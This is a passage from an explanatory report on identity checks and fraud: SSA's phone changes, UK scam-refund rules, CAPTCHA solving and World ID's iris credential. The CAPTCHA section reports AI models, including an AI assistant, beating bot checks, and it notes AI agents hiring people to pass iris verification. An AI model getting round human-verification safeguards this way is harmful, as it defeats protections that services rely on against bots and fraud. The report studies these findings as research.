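It is also unclear how many of the 2.1 million will visit an office. The March 2026 notice describes them as people who "use an alternate method", which could mean going online or asking their bank. SSA counts all of them as office visitors in its *Supporting Statement for my Social Security*, filed with the same application, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

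SSA estimates that each visitor will wait 23 minutes and spend nine minutes with a member of staff. For 2,084,532 visitors, that comes to 1.1 million hours a year for the public and the work of about 150 full-time employees for SSA. These figures exclude travel, which SSA counts in a different filing. CBPP used office locations and census data to calculate traffic-free driving times for people over 65. Half of this group would need at least 33 minutes for the round trip, and 13.5 million would need more than an hour. CBPP estimated that 1.93 million visits would require over a million hours of travel in total, which is about as long as visitors would spend in the offices.

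CBPP's *Abruptly Eliminating Social Security Phone Services Threatens Access to Benefits* found that about six million older people faced a round trip of more than 45 miles to an office, measured in a straight line. Commenters misstated this finding to SSA, saying that these people lived more than 45 minutes from an office and would spend over 90 minutes travelling. The agency repeated the claim in its replies without correcting it.

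### People with no easy route

Some people can't make the trip to an office at all, which averages don't show. CBPP cites survey estimates that over six million older Americans don't drive and nearly eight million have a condition or disability that makes it hard to leave home. Many of them also find the online option difficult. Commenters described clients with no smartphone or internet access, clients whose poor eyesight made the website hard to use, and clients who moved too often to pass address checks.

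Office staff will accept the online code in place of an acceptable identity document, such as a driving licence or passport, but opening the online account also requires a document. If a visitor has neither the code nor a document, staff schedule a second appointment and remind the visitor to bring identification.

People often change banks when their lives are already difficult. One commenter gave the examples of a widow whose husband had managed their money, a man moving closer to a relative who would care for him, and a woman replacing her accounts after identity theft. SSA accepted the point and added a description of the stress to its filing, but did not quantify it.

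SSA makes an exception for "dire need", which can cover people who are housebound, live in an institution or are banned from its offices. If a manager approves, staff ask the old questions over the telephone, a check that SSA considers unsafe. In July 2025 SSA expected 23,244 exceptions a year, and by 2026 it expected about 89,000.

Distances to Social Security offices are longest in Alaska, where CBPP counted three offices and some communities have no road to any of them. In October 2026, SSA said it had sent mobile teams to remote areas and nearly doubled the share of calls its Alaskan offices answered (Newsroom America, *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska*, 2026). It also planned to let Alaskans replace lost Social Security cards online, because the 15,000 who need one each year often travel far and at high cost.

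### Weighing the visits against the fraud

SSA has a reasonable case for a stricter check on bank account changes. Its identity questions were weak, and its inspector general had recommended better controls in 2012. A pensioner who loses a month's benefits may be unable to pay the rent, even if the agency later replaces the money. People who can go online also get faster changes, because SSA now makes them within one business day instead of holding them for 30 days. However, the old delay gave victims time to notice a change they hadn't made.

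The agency admitted that it had not done a cost-benefit analysis, but its figures can be used for a rough one. It values the public's time under the new process at $28.5 million a year and puts the government's costs at $14.5 million, which it first reported as $1.17 billion because of a calculation error. If all 2.1 million people drove to an office and spent 33 minutes travelling, their travel time would add about $27 million at the same hourly rate, bringing the total to about $70 million. If telephone calls accounted for 40% of the $100 million in losses, the code could save at most $40 million.

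The comparison is unfair to SSA because many of the 2.1 million may never visit an office, and the old telephone calls also took time. But it also assumes, in SSA's favor, that the code stops every theft by telephone and that no thieves move online, where SSA concedes that fraud also happens. The agency says direct deposit fraud is now "at an all-time low", but it gives no figures. It also introduced several other controls at about the same time, so how much the code contributed is unknown.

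Commenters suggested mailing a code to the beneficiary's registered address or checking identity at post offices, which might help people who can neither log in nor travel. SSA said it would explore other methods. A mailed code would need its own safeguard, because callers can still change their address by answering the old questions, and a thief could use this to redirect the letter.

### Three complaints about bank checks

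Bank customers have taken similar complaints to ombudsmen, with little success. In August 2025 an older New Zealander, whom the Banking Ombudsman Scheme calls Georgia, rang her bank about her statements and failed its identity check. The bank asked up to four questions and allowed one wrong answer. She could not answer two of the first three, including when she had opened a particular account. In *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026), the scheme accepted that few long-standing customers would know this date, but it found the other questions fair and did not uphold her complaint. She still had the online access she believed she had lost. The scheme did suggest that the bank review its questions with older and disabled customers in mind.

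In Britain, Mr S, a Halifax customer, asked in November 2025 to set up voice recognition and to have his disability recorded. The bank told him he was not eligible for voice recognition and would not say why, but said he could use other security measures. The Financial Ombudsman Service rejected his complaint in decision DRN-6253088. The ombudsman reasoned that the technology doesn't suit everyone, that security systems are mainly a matter for the bank's commercial judgment, and that a bank may keep the details of those systems private. It is unclear from the decision whether his disability affected the refusal, and Mr S could not find out because the bank was allowed to withhold its reason.

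In the third complaint, a New Zealander argued on his wife's behalf that a bank discriminated against older people and breached the Human Rights Act when it began requiring customers to approve online banking actions in its app. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme rejected the claim in *Bank’s authentication change did not discriminate against older customers* (2025) because the rule applied to customers of every age, had a genuine security purpose and came with proper notice. The bank had also met its duty to consider older and disabled customers, since anyone who couldn't use the app could still bank by telephone or at a branch.

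## Britain's rule that banks refund customers tricked into paying

When an identity check fails and money leaves an account, who bears the loss under British law depends first on who ordered the payment. A payment is unauthorised if a thief makes it without the account holder's consent, for example with forged credentials. It is authorised if the account holder makes it, even if a fraudster has deceived her about the recipient or the reason. Banks call this kind of deception authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

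### One cloned voice, two results

If a thief clones a customer's voice, gets past her bank's voice check and sends himself £9,000, she hasn't authorised the payment. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, the bank must therefore refund her, minus at most £35, normally by the end of the next business day. It can refuse if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her security details, but having a voice that other people can record is hardly negligence. The bank's record that the caller passed the check does not necessarily prove that she made the call, though an ombudsman who reasoned as in the First Direct case might still treat it as evidence against her.

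Suppose a thief clones the voice of a customer's son, rings her and begs for £9,000. She logs in and sends it. The bank has authenticated the right person, and until 2024 customers in her position had no general right to a refund. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank does not breach its duty of care by carrying out a customer's clear instruction, even if a fraudster tricked her into giving it.

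Many large banks had signed a voluntary refund code. *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics, reports that signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses to these scams in 2023, while most other firms together refunded 17%.

Some payments fall between authorised and unauthorised. If a caller persuades a customer to hand over control of her account and then makes the payment himself, it may count as unauthorised. The bank and the customer are then likely to argue about whether she was grossly negligent.

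### What the rule requires

In 2023 Parliament told the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees Britain's payment networks, to make refunds for authorised fraud compulsory. The rule, set out in the regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), applies to payments made since 7 October 2024. It protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities when they pay through Faster Payments, the network behind most online transfers, or CHAPS, which handles large ones. The sending and receiving accounts must both be in the UK.

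The customer's bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim and may deduct an excess of up to £100. It has five business days to pay, or up to 35 if it needs more information, and can reject a claim made more than 13 months after the last payment. After refunding the customer, it recovers half the cost from the bank that received the money.

The bank can also refuse to refund a customer who lied about the fraud or was grossly negligent, which means she showed "a significant degree of carelessness". To refuse for gross negligence, the bank must prove that she carelessly failed to do one of four things: heed a specific warning about the payment, report the fraud promptly, answer reasonable questions, or let the bank involve the police. Failing to recognise a cloned voice is not one of the four, but she could lose the refund if she ignored a warning that the payment was probably a scam.

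Neither the negligence exception nor the excess applies to a customer whose circumstances made her especially susceptible to the fraud. Bereavement or long-term illness could count. The bank has to judge each case separately, because a vulnerable customer isn't necessarily vulnerable to every scam.

For the £9,000 that the customer sent to her supposed son, the costs fall like this:

| | Bank deducts the £100 | Bank chooses not to |
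|---|---|---|
| Customer's refund | £8,900 | £9,000 |
| Receiving bank pays | £4,450 | £4,450 |
| Customer's own bank pays | £4,450 | £4,550 |
| Customer loses | £100 | nothing |

The receiving bank's share is the same in both columns because the rule calculates it as if the customer's bank had deducted the full excess. If the banks later recover any of the money, they divide it under a separate formula. If she had sent £120,000, she would have lost at least £35,000 unless her bank chose to refund more than the limit. If she had sent the money to an account in Spain, the rule would not have required any refund.

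Poor identity proofing can also now cost the receiving bank money. If it opens an account for someone who used a forged selfie, it owes half of each refund on a payment into that account.

### How much victims get back

In the rule's first 18 months, to March 2026, banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were eligible, and refunds averaged a little over £1,000 per eligible claim. Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days.

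The 88% leaves out all claims that banks judged ineligible. Counts that include more of the losses give lower figures, including one from UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association. UK Finance also says that banks refund almost all unauthorised fraud.

| Count | Losses included | Share refunded |
|---|---|---|
| Payment Systems Regulator, October 2024 to March 2026 | Claims that banks accepted as eligible | 88% |
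| Frontier Economics, January to September 2025 | Confirmed scams over Faster Payments within the UK | 65% |
| UK Finance, 2025 | All authorised fraud, including payments abroad and by larger companies | 61% |

The middle figure is the best measure of what the rule changed, because Frontier Economics calculated it in much the same way for the period before the rule, when it was 54%. The 11-point rise is a real gain for victims, but much smaller than the 88% figure suggests.

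Refunds also depend on where the customer banks. Frontier Economics found refund rates between 21% and 94% at different firms, though some of the spread comes from differences in record-keeping. One firm rejected over a quarter of claims because the customer had not been cautious enough, while others never used that exception.

The 13-month deadline may exclude many victims of investment fraud. A company that represents such victims found that they took as long as 18 months on average to report the fraud. Its clients may be slower than most. The rule was too new for the evaluation to measure the deadline's effect.

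### Whether fraud has fallen

Frontier Economics estimates that the monthly value of these scams was 21% lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Yet UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) shows that losses to authorised fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called it the sharpest increase since the pandemic boom in such scams.

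Both can be right because they date scams differently. Frontier Economics dated each scam by when it happened and counted only those reported within six months. UK Finance dates a case by when the bank closed it, so its 2025 total includes investment frauds that began before the rule. When Frontier Economics left out investment scams and dated the rest by when they were claimed, its trends broadly matched UK Finance's. UK Finance still objected that relying only on transaction dates gives "an incomplete picture of fraud".

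Newer figures make it doubtful that the fall has lasted. In the first half of 2026, authorised fraud losses were £316 million, up 22% from a year earlier, and cases rose by 25%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). About 69% of those cases were purchase scams, where the victim pays for goods that never arrive. Victims usually notice this quickly, so late reporting can't explain much of the rise in cases. Some of the rise may come from cases the scheme doesn't cover, since the regulator describes the number of claims under its rule as steady.

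It is also hard to show that the rule caused the earlier fall, because it applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. According to the evaluation, the firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut it by 52% to 94%, while none of the five that had received the least cut it by more than 23%. Some of that improvement would probably have happened without the rule, since firms with an unusually bad year tend to move back towards the average. The interviews are more persuasive. One firm that had not signed the old code said the rule prompted a review led by its chief executive, and called it "the main driver behind the investment".

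### No count of AI-assisted fraud

None of these figures shows how much authorised fraud involves AI. UK Finance sorts cases into eight types, such as romance and investment scams, by the story the victim believed, so a scam using a cloned voice goes into the same category as one using a human mimic. Frontier Economics mentions AI only as a reason why fraud might have grown without the rule.

Which? (2026), a consumer group, blamed "AI-driven scams" for the growth in fraud in 2025, and City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) reports UK Finance's view that AI has made it easier for criminals to start. Both claims are plausible, but losses fell that year in the categories where cloned voices should matter most. Losses to people impersonating banks or the police fell to £55.5 million and losses to other impersonators to £36.9 million, both the lowest since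 2020. Fraud by impersonating chief executives cost £5.6 million. The growth came from purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams, where AI may help to write messages or fake a celebrity's endorsement.

Unauthorised losses through telephone banking, where a fraudster with a cloned voice would have to fool the bank, were the lowest ever reported. This is some evidence against widespread but hidden voiceprint fraud, though the low losses may partly reflect how few people now bank by telephone.

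### The case against making banks pay

Banks had reason to stop fraud before 2024, but the threat of having to refund victims seems to have given them more reason, particularly to act on accounts that receive stolen money. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 per claim but cut it to £85,000 shortly before the rule took effect, partly to protect payment firms' finances. Which? argued that this "reduces the incentives for banks" to prevent fraud, according to Scottish Financial News' *PRS confirms £85,000 scam reimbursement limit* (2024). The effect on incentives is probably small, because the limit covers more than 95% of the value of eligible losses. But it matters a great deal to the few people who lose more than the limit. Firms that had signed the old voluntary code refunded an average of 37% of the amount above £85,000.

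Refunds might also make customers careless. The regulator sees no sign of this, since banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution. But the rejection rate is a poor measure of caution, because banks told Frontier Economics that it is hard to reject claims on this ground even when they think a customer was careless. A better reason to doubt that refunds have made customers careless is that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and it can't affect the behaviour of those who don't know about it. Customers could become less careful as more of them learn about the rule.

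False claims appear rare, though a few firms suspect there are more than they can prove. Banks rejected 0.2% of claims, worth 0.5% of the total value, because the customer had invented the fraud.

The evaluation found more warnings and delays, mostly for riskier payments, but no drop in the use of Faster Payments. As with Social Security's office visits, an average can hide a heavy burden on a few people, such as a house buyer whose bank holds back the deposit.

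The worry about small firms has more support. Total refunds across the industry did not change, because a fall in fraud offset the higher refund rate. But the change in individual firms' annual costs ranged from a £14 million fall to an £18 million rise. For one firm, the increase equalled 2.6% of revenue. Prevention and administration cost the industry another £44 million to £56 million a year.

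After subtracting those costs, the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. That estimate depends heavily on whether criminals moved elsewhere. Losses on payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that rise, and if scams not yet reported fell as much as the others, the net result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule probably did more good than harm, because fraud would otherwise have grown. That is reasonable, but nobody can measure how much fraud there would have been without the rule.

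Banks complain mainly that they pay for scams while the companies that carry them do not. UK Finance says that 66% of cases in 2025 began online and 17% through telephone networks. But online platforms and telephone networks each accounted for 33% of losses in the first half of 2026, so calls and texts lead to fewer but larger frauds. Banks would gain from sharing the bill, but they are right that the refund rule places no obligations on platforms or telephone companies. The Payment Systems Regulator has promised to publish data by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use.

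### The European Union, the United States and Singapore

EU law also requires refunds for unauthorised payments, but as of late 2026 it gives customers no general right to a refund if they were tricked into paying. Negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a new Payment Services Regulation that will apply only after a long transition. It will require a bank to refund a customer who paid because a fraudster posed as that bank, provided she tells the bank and the police. A customer fooled by a cloned voice will therefore qualify if the caller posed as an employee of her bank, but not if he posed as her son. The regulation goes further than Britain's rule on platforms. Those that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it will owe money to banks that have refunded the victims.

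In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers, in many cases to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days. It covers transfers a thief makes with a code he tricked her into revealing, but not payments she sends herself. It also excludes wire transfers and most one-off transfers ordered by telephone, which a thief with a cloned voice might request from bank staff. State law on payment orders may apply instead, and the outcome can then depend on whether the bank's security procedure was commercially reasonable. A customer could argue that voice matching was not, since federal agencies may no longer use it.

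Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has applied since December 2024 to payments that a thief makes with login details obtained by phishing. The bank bears the whole loss if it failed in a listed duty, such as sending transaction alerts. Unlike Britain's rule, the framework can also make a telephone company pay, if the bank met its duties but the company failed in its own, such as filtering scam texts. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss. The framework doesn't cover payments that customers authorise themselves, so a parent tricked by a cloned voice into sending money gets nothing from it.

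### Why a deceived company usually pays for itself

Britain's refund rule excludes larger companies, which lawmakers generally expect to run their own controls and buy insurance. General banking law rarely helps them either. A bank may be liable if it ignores clear signs that a director is using his control of a company's account to steal from it, because he has no real authority to make those payments. But the employee at Arup was honest and had authority to pay, so the bank was following the company's instruction. In the Fideuram case, the company deceived was itself the bank. In Britain, accounts that mostly belong to businesses lost £76 million to authorised fraud in 2025.

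Ordinary crime insurance may not cover such a loss. Many policies cover "computer fraud", and American courts have disagreed about whether that includes tricking an employee into paying. The software company Medidata wired $4.8 million after receiving emails in its president's name and a call from a supposed lawyer. An appeals court ruled in 2018 that its policy covered the loss, because the fraudsters had manipulated its email system to disguise the sender. The oil company Apache lost a similar case in 2016. That fraud began with a telephone call, and an employee checked the request by ringing the number on the fraudsters' own letter. The court considered the email that followed the first call incidental. A company deceived by a cloned voice on an ordinary call might also fail to recover its loss under such a policy.

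Insurers sell separate cover for "social engineering", meaning fraud by deceiving staff. It often pays no more than $100,000 to $250,000 unless the company buys a higher limit. A $250,000 payout would have covered 1% of Arup's loss. Many policies also require staff to confirm new payment details by calling a known number, so the insurer may refuse to pay if nobody made that call.

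## Iris scans as proof of a unique person: World ID

Websites have relied on CAPTCHAs for about two decades to check that a user is human. These are puzzles that people were supposed to pass and software was supposed to fail. In the best known, Google's reCAPTCHA, the user sees a grid of photographs and has to pick out those that show a particular object, such as a bus.

### Puzzles that software can solve

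In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used free image-recognition models on an ordinary laptop to pass 463 of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions (92.6%). On 1,000 puzzles that the researchers had answered by hand, the models got only 58% of one type exactly right and 43.5% of a harder type. But reCAPTCHA offers another puzzle after a failure and seems to tolerate small mistakes. If each try has a 43.5% chance of success, at least one of five independent tries will succeed 94% of the time. The successful sessions took a median of three puzzles and 57 seconds.

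The researchers also gave plain-language instructions to an AI assistant, Claude Sonnet 5, which solved 95.5% of a sample of the easier puzzles and 50.5% of the harder ones. But it was slow, and live sessions often expired before it finished.

Some other puzzles are harder for software. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) solved 46.8% of 225 puzzles from 20 families using Gemini 2.5 Pro, by then an old model. *CAPTURE* (2025) found that 11 models were still less accurate than people. But a new puzzle may not stay hard for long once someone trains a model on it. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 56.8% of the test puzzles, while training raised a smaller open model's score from 39.3% to 84.2%.

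Anyone could get past CAPTCHAs without AI by paying people to solve them. By 2010, this cost as little as $1 per thousand, according to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026). Sivakorn and Gottlieb's assistant cost about $150 per thousand for the easier type, so human solvers at the old price would still be far cheaper. A solved CAPTCHA doesn't show that the person who solved it is the one using the account.

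### From an eye to 12,800 bits

World ID is a working personhood credential that replaces the puzzle with a scan of the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil. It comes from World, a project formerly called Worldcoin. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, develops it.

To enrol, a person visits an Orb, a spherical device that photographs both eyes. Biometric Update's *World ID* explains that the Orb uses several camera angles and kinds of light to detect forgeries, and that a secure chip inside it signs the result.

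Software then turns the texture of each iris into a string of ones and zeros called an iris code. In Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*, a technical paper by World's developers and outside cryptographers, the code has 12,800 bits. A second string, the mask, marks the bits to ignore because an eyelash or eyelid covered that part of the eye. To compare two scans, the system counts the bits that differ and divides by the number visible in both:

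distance = differing bits ÷ bits visible in both scans

If 10,000 bits are visible in both codes, codes from two different people will differ in about 5,000 of them, as random strings would, giving a distance of 0.5. Two scans of one eye differ much less. The *Biometrics* chapter of the Worldcoin white paper reports that even heavy noise added to an image changed its code by a distance of less than 0.2. The system treats two scans as the same eye if the distance between their codes is below a threshold. It repeats the comparison at 31 slightly different rotations because people tilt their heads.

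### Comparing a newcomer with everyone

World has to compare each newcomer with everybody already enrolled to stop people enrolling again, whereas a phone's face unlock compares its user with one stored record. World's comparison requires a central service, which Tools for Humanity originally ran, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, part of a copy of the white paper.

Bloemen and colleagues designed a way to do this without giving any one party the codes. The Orb splits each bit into shares and sends them to three parties. In a simple version, a device could split 7 into 52, −80 and 35, which add up to 7 but reveal nothing individually. The parties compute on their shares and learn only whether the newcomer matches someone. This technique, secure multiparty computation, assumes that most of the parties are honest, so two of the three could defeat it by colluding.

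Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports that the organisations running the later version of this system include the South Korean university KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs any of the computers involved.

Checking a newcomer against everyone already enrolled should take only about a quarter of a second. With 18 million people enrolled, two eyes each and 31 rotations per eye, the check needs about 1.1 billion comparisons. Bloemen and colleagues reached 4.29 billion a second with eight high-end graphics processors at each party.

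### Why one false match in 10,000 is far too many

NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000 is tolerable when a system compares a stranger with one customer's record, but World ID compares a stranger at an Orb with 18 million records. If each comparison has a false match rate *p* and the comparisons are independent, the chance that a newcomer falsely matches at least one of *N* enrolled people is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

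| False match rate per comparison | Expected false matches per newcomer | Newcomers wrongly turned away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (NIST's login limit) | 1,800 | practically all |
| 1 in 1 million (World's early, cautious estimate) | 18 | practically all |
| 1 in 9 million (a published iris system) | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 100 million (a leading commercial system) | 0.18 | 16% |
| 1 in 18 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% |

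To turn away no more than one honest newcomer in 1,000, the system needs a false match rate 1.8 million times lower than NIST's limit. The requirement gets stricter as more people enrol.

Using both eyes makes this achievable. If the system declares a match only when both irises match the same person, and errors in the two eyes are independent, the false match rate falls from 1 in 9 million to roughly 1 in 80 trillion. About one newcomer in 4.6 million would then be wrongly turned away. Accepting a match on either eye would instead raise the false match rate, and according to the white paper, that rule would stop working after a few million users.

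A large database provides some evidence that irises are distinctive enough. Daugman, the computer scientist who invented iris codes, compared 632,500 iris images with one another, about 200 billion pairs, and put the false match rate at less than 1 in 200 billion with suitable thresholds. *Iris entropy capacity* compares the problem to the puzzle about shared birthdays, in which the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Eighteen million people form about 162 trillion pairs. At a rate of 1 in 200 billion, about 810 of those pairs would match falsely, involving only a tiny share of the people enrolled.

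At an Orb, unlike at a bank, a false match turns away an honest person, and a false non-match lets someone who already has a World ID get a second one. Requiring both eyes to match makes false non-matches more common, because a returning user escapes detection if either eye fails to match. Based on the white paper's figures, the chance of escaping detection would be about 1 in 3,600 with the published iris system but 1 in 11 with the commercial one, which used a stricter threshold.

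In NIST's 2026 results for one iris algorithm, using both eyes instead of one cut the share of enrolled people it missed from 11.3% to 0.6%. The algorithm searched records of 500,000 people, with the threshold set so that one search in 1,000 for an unenrolled person produced a false match. Ordinary miss rates like these understate the risk of someone getting a second World ID, because the people tested weren't trying to avoid recognition, and someone who was could disguise an eye.

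### The credential on the phone and one code per service

When someone logs in to a website with World ID, their phone uses a secret key rather than the iris code. The phone creates this key at enrolment, and World adds the matching public key to a list of enrolled people. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* describes how the phone can later prove that its key matches an entry on that list without revealing which entry. This is a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

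A proof of membership alone wouldn't stop one person from opening 50 accounts, because the service couldn't tell members apart. The phone therefore also sends a nullifier, a code that the system derives from the user, the service and the action the user is taking (Docs.rs, *world id primitives*).

Suppose Ana opens an account on a forum and her phone sends the code 4F1. If she tries to open another, her phone sends 4F1 again and the forum refuses. The code depends on the service, so when she joins a dating app her phone sends a different one, perhaps 9B7, and the two companies can't tell from the codes that both belong to Ana. The forum can also allow one vote per person in each poll by treating every poll as a separate action.

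The companies might still link her accounts by other means, such as her email or network address. The nullifier only avoids adding another way to link them.

Early World IDs depended on one phone. According to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*, accounts in the version World announced in April 2026 work on several devices, and users can replace their keys or recover a lost account. Docs.rs' *world-id-primitives 0.9.0* explains that a service can also start a session, which lets it check later that it is still dealing with the same World ID. This check authenticates the credential, so the session looks the same if somebody else now has the phone.

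### Eighteen million people and a few large customers

By its own count, World had verified about 18 million people by April 2026, compared with its original goal of a billion. They had used their credentials 150 million times, an average of about eight times each, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication but some aren't buying it*. In June, Tools for Humanity, which had more than 500 employees, began cutting jobs, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), which cites Business Insider.

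World has had more success finding companies to use the credential. Tinder accepts it in Japan, where it helps check users' ages, and has extended support to the United States, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. Apps will pay World a fee for proving that their users are human. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that Zoom and Docusign have integrations, and that the World Foundation raised $52 million in July to expand on all three platforms. In October the project introduced tools for banks, which Singal (2026) describes in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

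A service that accepts World ID may not require an iris scan. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels of check, based on a selfie, a government document or an Orb, and each service chooses which level to require. Only the Orb compares a newcomer's irises with everyone else's. World's "Proof of Human" still required a visit to an Orb as of October, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). A website that accepts a selfie relies on a check much like the ones that face swaps have beaten at banks.

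### Selling or lending an account

If a real person enrols honestly at an Orb and then sells the credential, the buyer holds an account that belongs to someone else, even though every step of the enrolment worked.

This happened at Idena, an earlier project that used live tests instead of biometrics. Members had to solve puzzles designed for people, all at the same time, so that nobody could take the test for two accounts. According to Porcelli, "puppeteers" rented members' keys. A different real person passed the test for each account, but one puppeteer could control several accounts.

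In May 2023, CoinDesk reported on a black market for World IDs in China. In 2026, researchers found offers of paid credential fraud on marketplaces where AI agents hire people. An agent that can't pass an iris scan can therefore look for a person who can, much as spammers once bought CAPTCHA solutions. Neither finding shows how many of the 18 million accounts are controlled by someone other than the person who was scanned.

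World's design makes this kind of fraud more expensive. A CAPTCHA solver can work through thousands of puzzles, but a rented World ID gives the buyer only one account at a service that enforces a limit of one per person. Someone who wants 1,000 accounts there needs 1,000 enrolled people. At a hypothetical $20 each, that would cost $20,000, compared with $1 for 1,000 CAPTCHA solutions at the 2010 price. That might deter a spammer, but a political campaign or a gang targeting bank bonuses might still pay it.

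World says its credential should be hard to share, according to Dock's *Inside World ID*, which summarises a talk about the system. WorldDAO's *World ID* treats authentication and recovery as parts of the design, and newer products add a selfie check when the credential is used. The check helps against a thief who has stolen the phone and can't forge the owner's face, but it does little against an owner who sells access to the credential and takes a selfie whenever the buyer asks. Account recovery may deter such sales better, because the seller could later take the account back.

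### Paying people to enrol

World has offered its own cryptocurrency to people who enroll. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* reports that critics see this as bribing people to give up sensitive data.

Few people will travel to an Orb for a credential that few websites accept, and few websites will accept it until more people have it. Paying people to sign up solves this problem for World, but it also attracts people who want the money and have no use for the credential. They lose nothing by selling it afterwards, so the payments probably increase the supply of accounts for rent.

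### Trusting the Orb

An Orb-level World ID is proof of a unique person only if the Orb scanned a living eye. The uniqueness check can't confirm that it did. If an attacker extracted an Orb's signing key and submitted random iris codes, each code would differ from the enrolled codes about as much as a real new person's would, so the system would accept them all as new people.

*The Orb's Eye*, published by the US defence research institute INSS, lists compromised Orbs and the covert acquisition of World IDs among the risks. World's white paper acknowledges that no hardware is perfectly secure. It also names Tools for Humanity as the issuer of the Orb credential, so a website cannot check the credential with a second organisation.

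Tools for Humanity's *About the Orb* says that much of the device is open source, and it publishes software and hardware designs. Outsiders can look for flaws in these designs, but they also need evidence that a particular Orb runs the published software. WorldDAO's *Hardware* proposes using several manufacturers and distributors. This would make World less dependent on one company, but each additional manufacturer could also leak a key.

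### People who can't or won't be scanned

Some people live far from any Orb, and others have eyes that scan badly. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* warns that eye disorders may reduce accuracy, and so may alcohol, by dilating the pupil. If the system wrongly matches someone with an earlier user, she can't use a passport to prove that they are different people, because World keeps no names.

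Many more people could enrol but don't want to. For *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation*, Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people about such credentials and found them wary of unknown risks in a new technology. Participants suggested government supervision of issuers, credentials that expire and periodic biometric checks. Periodic checks would make renting out a credential more awkward, but would also mean more scanning for people who already dislike it. With so few participants, the study is better evidence of what kinds of worries people have than of how common those worries are.

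In response to privacy concerns, World says that the Orb encrypts the images, sends them to the user's phone and deletes its own copy. Because the database is split, no single operator holds readable iris codes. These are serious protections, but users have to trust every Orb to delete its images, and they can't replace their irises if an Orb fails to do so. People who refuse the scan can use World's selfie or document levels, which leave out the comparison that distinguishes the Orb credential.

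### Regulators' orders

Authorities in several countries have restricted the project, for different reasons.

| Country | Decision | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | In March 2024 the data protection authority ordered a halt of up to three months, after complaints about poor information, scans of minors and consent that people couldn't withdraw | It accused the authority of circumventing EU law, but a court refused to suspend the order |
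| Kenya | The government suspended enrolment in August 2023, and in May 2025 the High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data, partly because payment had induced people to consent | It paused scanning in 2023 and promised better crowd control and work with officials |
| Brazil | In January 2025 the data protection authority banned payment for iris scans, on the ground that consent has to be free | It said it followed the law, then appealed and lost |
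| Indonesia | In May 2025 the communications ministry suspended the service's registration over irregularities in the permits of its local partners | It paused scanning and asked for clarity about the permits |

Spain's order has expired. In June 2024 the company promised not to resume scanning there before the end of the year, unless the data protection authority in Bavaria, which leads the EU case, decided sooner. In December the Bavarian authority ordered the company to give users a proper way to have their data deleted. The company appealed, arguing that its new method of splitting iris codes had made them anonymous.

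That dispute affects the whole design. Deleting someone's iris code lets her go back to an Orb and enrol as a new person, but she can't withdraw from the database if World keeps it. World could keep the codes of people who leave and use them only to block second enrolments, but it would still be refusing their requests for deletion.

Brazil's authority confirmed its ban on payments in March 2025 and added a daily fine for breaches. A parliamentary commission extended a separate investigation that September, according to Biometric Update. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy commission ordered Tools for Humanity to stop processing data, and the company said it would appeal, Biometric Update reported. It is unclear whether Indonesia has restored the suspended registration, or how far the company has resumed work in Kenya.

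These authorities objected to how the company obtained consent, whom it scanned and what it did with the data, but none of them found that iris codes fail to tell people apart.

### Human, unique and present

An Orb-level World ID is good evidence that a living human enrolled, as long as the Orb is sound. It is also fairly good evidence that the person hadn't enrolled before, though the published error rates come from people who weren't trying to cheat.

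However, "unique" means only that each credential started with a different pair of eyes. If 10,000 World IDs are used to vote in an online poll, 10,000 different people enrolled, but one buyer might control 500 of their accounts. World ID limits Sybil attacks by making them costly, but it can't rule them out.

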